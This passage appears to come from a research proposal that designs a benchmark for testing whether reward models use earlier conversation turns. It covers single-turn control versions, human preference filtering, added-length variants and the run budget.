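Y may have failed because it gives too little weight to early turns, or because it doesn't connect driving with the distance to a station. *TurnWise* (2026) suggests a way to tell which. It tests how well language models write replies, rather than how well reward models score them, by comparing a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its replies to equivalent single-turn prompts. To adapt this test to Y, the researcher would put the whole request into one message, once with "I don't drive" and once with "I'll have a car", and have Y score both replies again for each version. If Y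 now gets both versions right, the problem was how it used earlier turns.

People should choose between the replies in every version, and the benchmark should keep only items where nearly all of them prefer A in the original and B in the reversed version. Their choices in the version without the driving exchange show which reply is better by default. Paraphrasing the user's messages, as *RMGAP* does with its prompts, would also help check that the result doesn't depend on the wording. Ordinary preference data could supply many of the reply pairs, since most multi-turn pairs differ only in the final turn, as Li and colleagues point out in *MUSIC*.

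To study length, the researcher can add unrelated exchanges to the same items, much as Tang and colleagues put irrelevant text back into their training examples. Every length then has the same tasks and replies, so a fall in the pass rate can't come from a change in either. Judges should see each version with the two replies in both orders, and the results should list unusable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

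Scoring two replies for each of an item's four versions takes eight runs. With 500 items at each of four lengths, the total is 16,000 runs per reward model. A pass rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points at each length.
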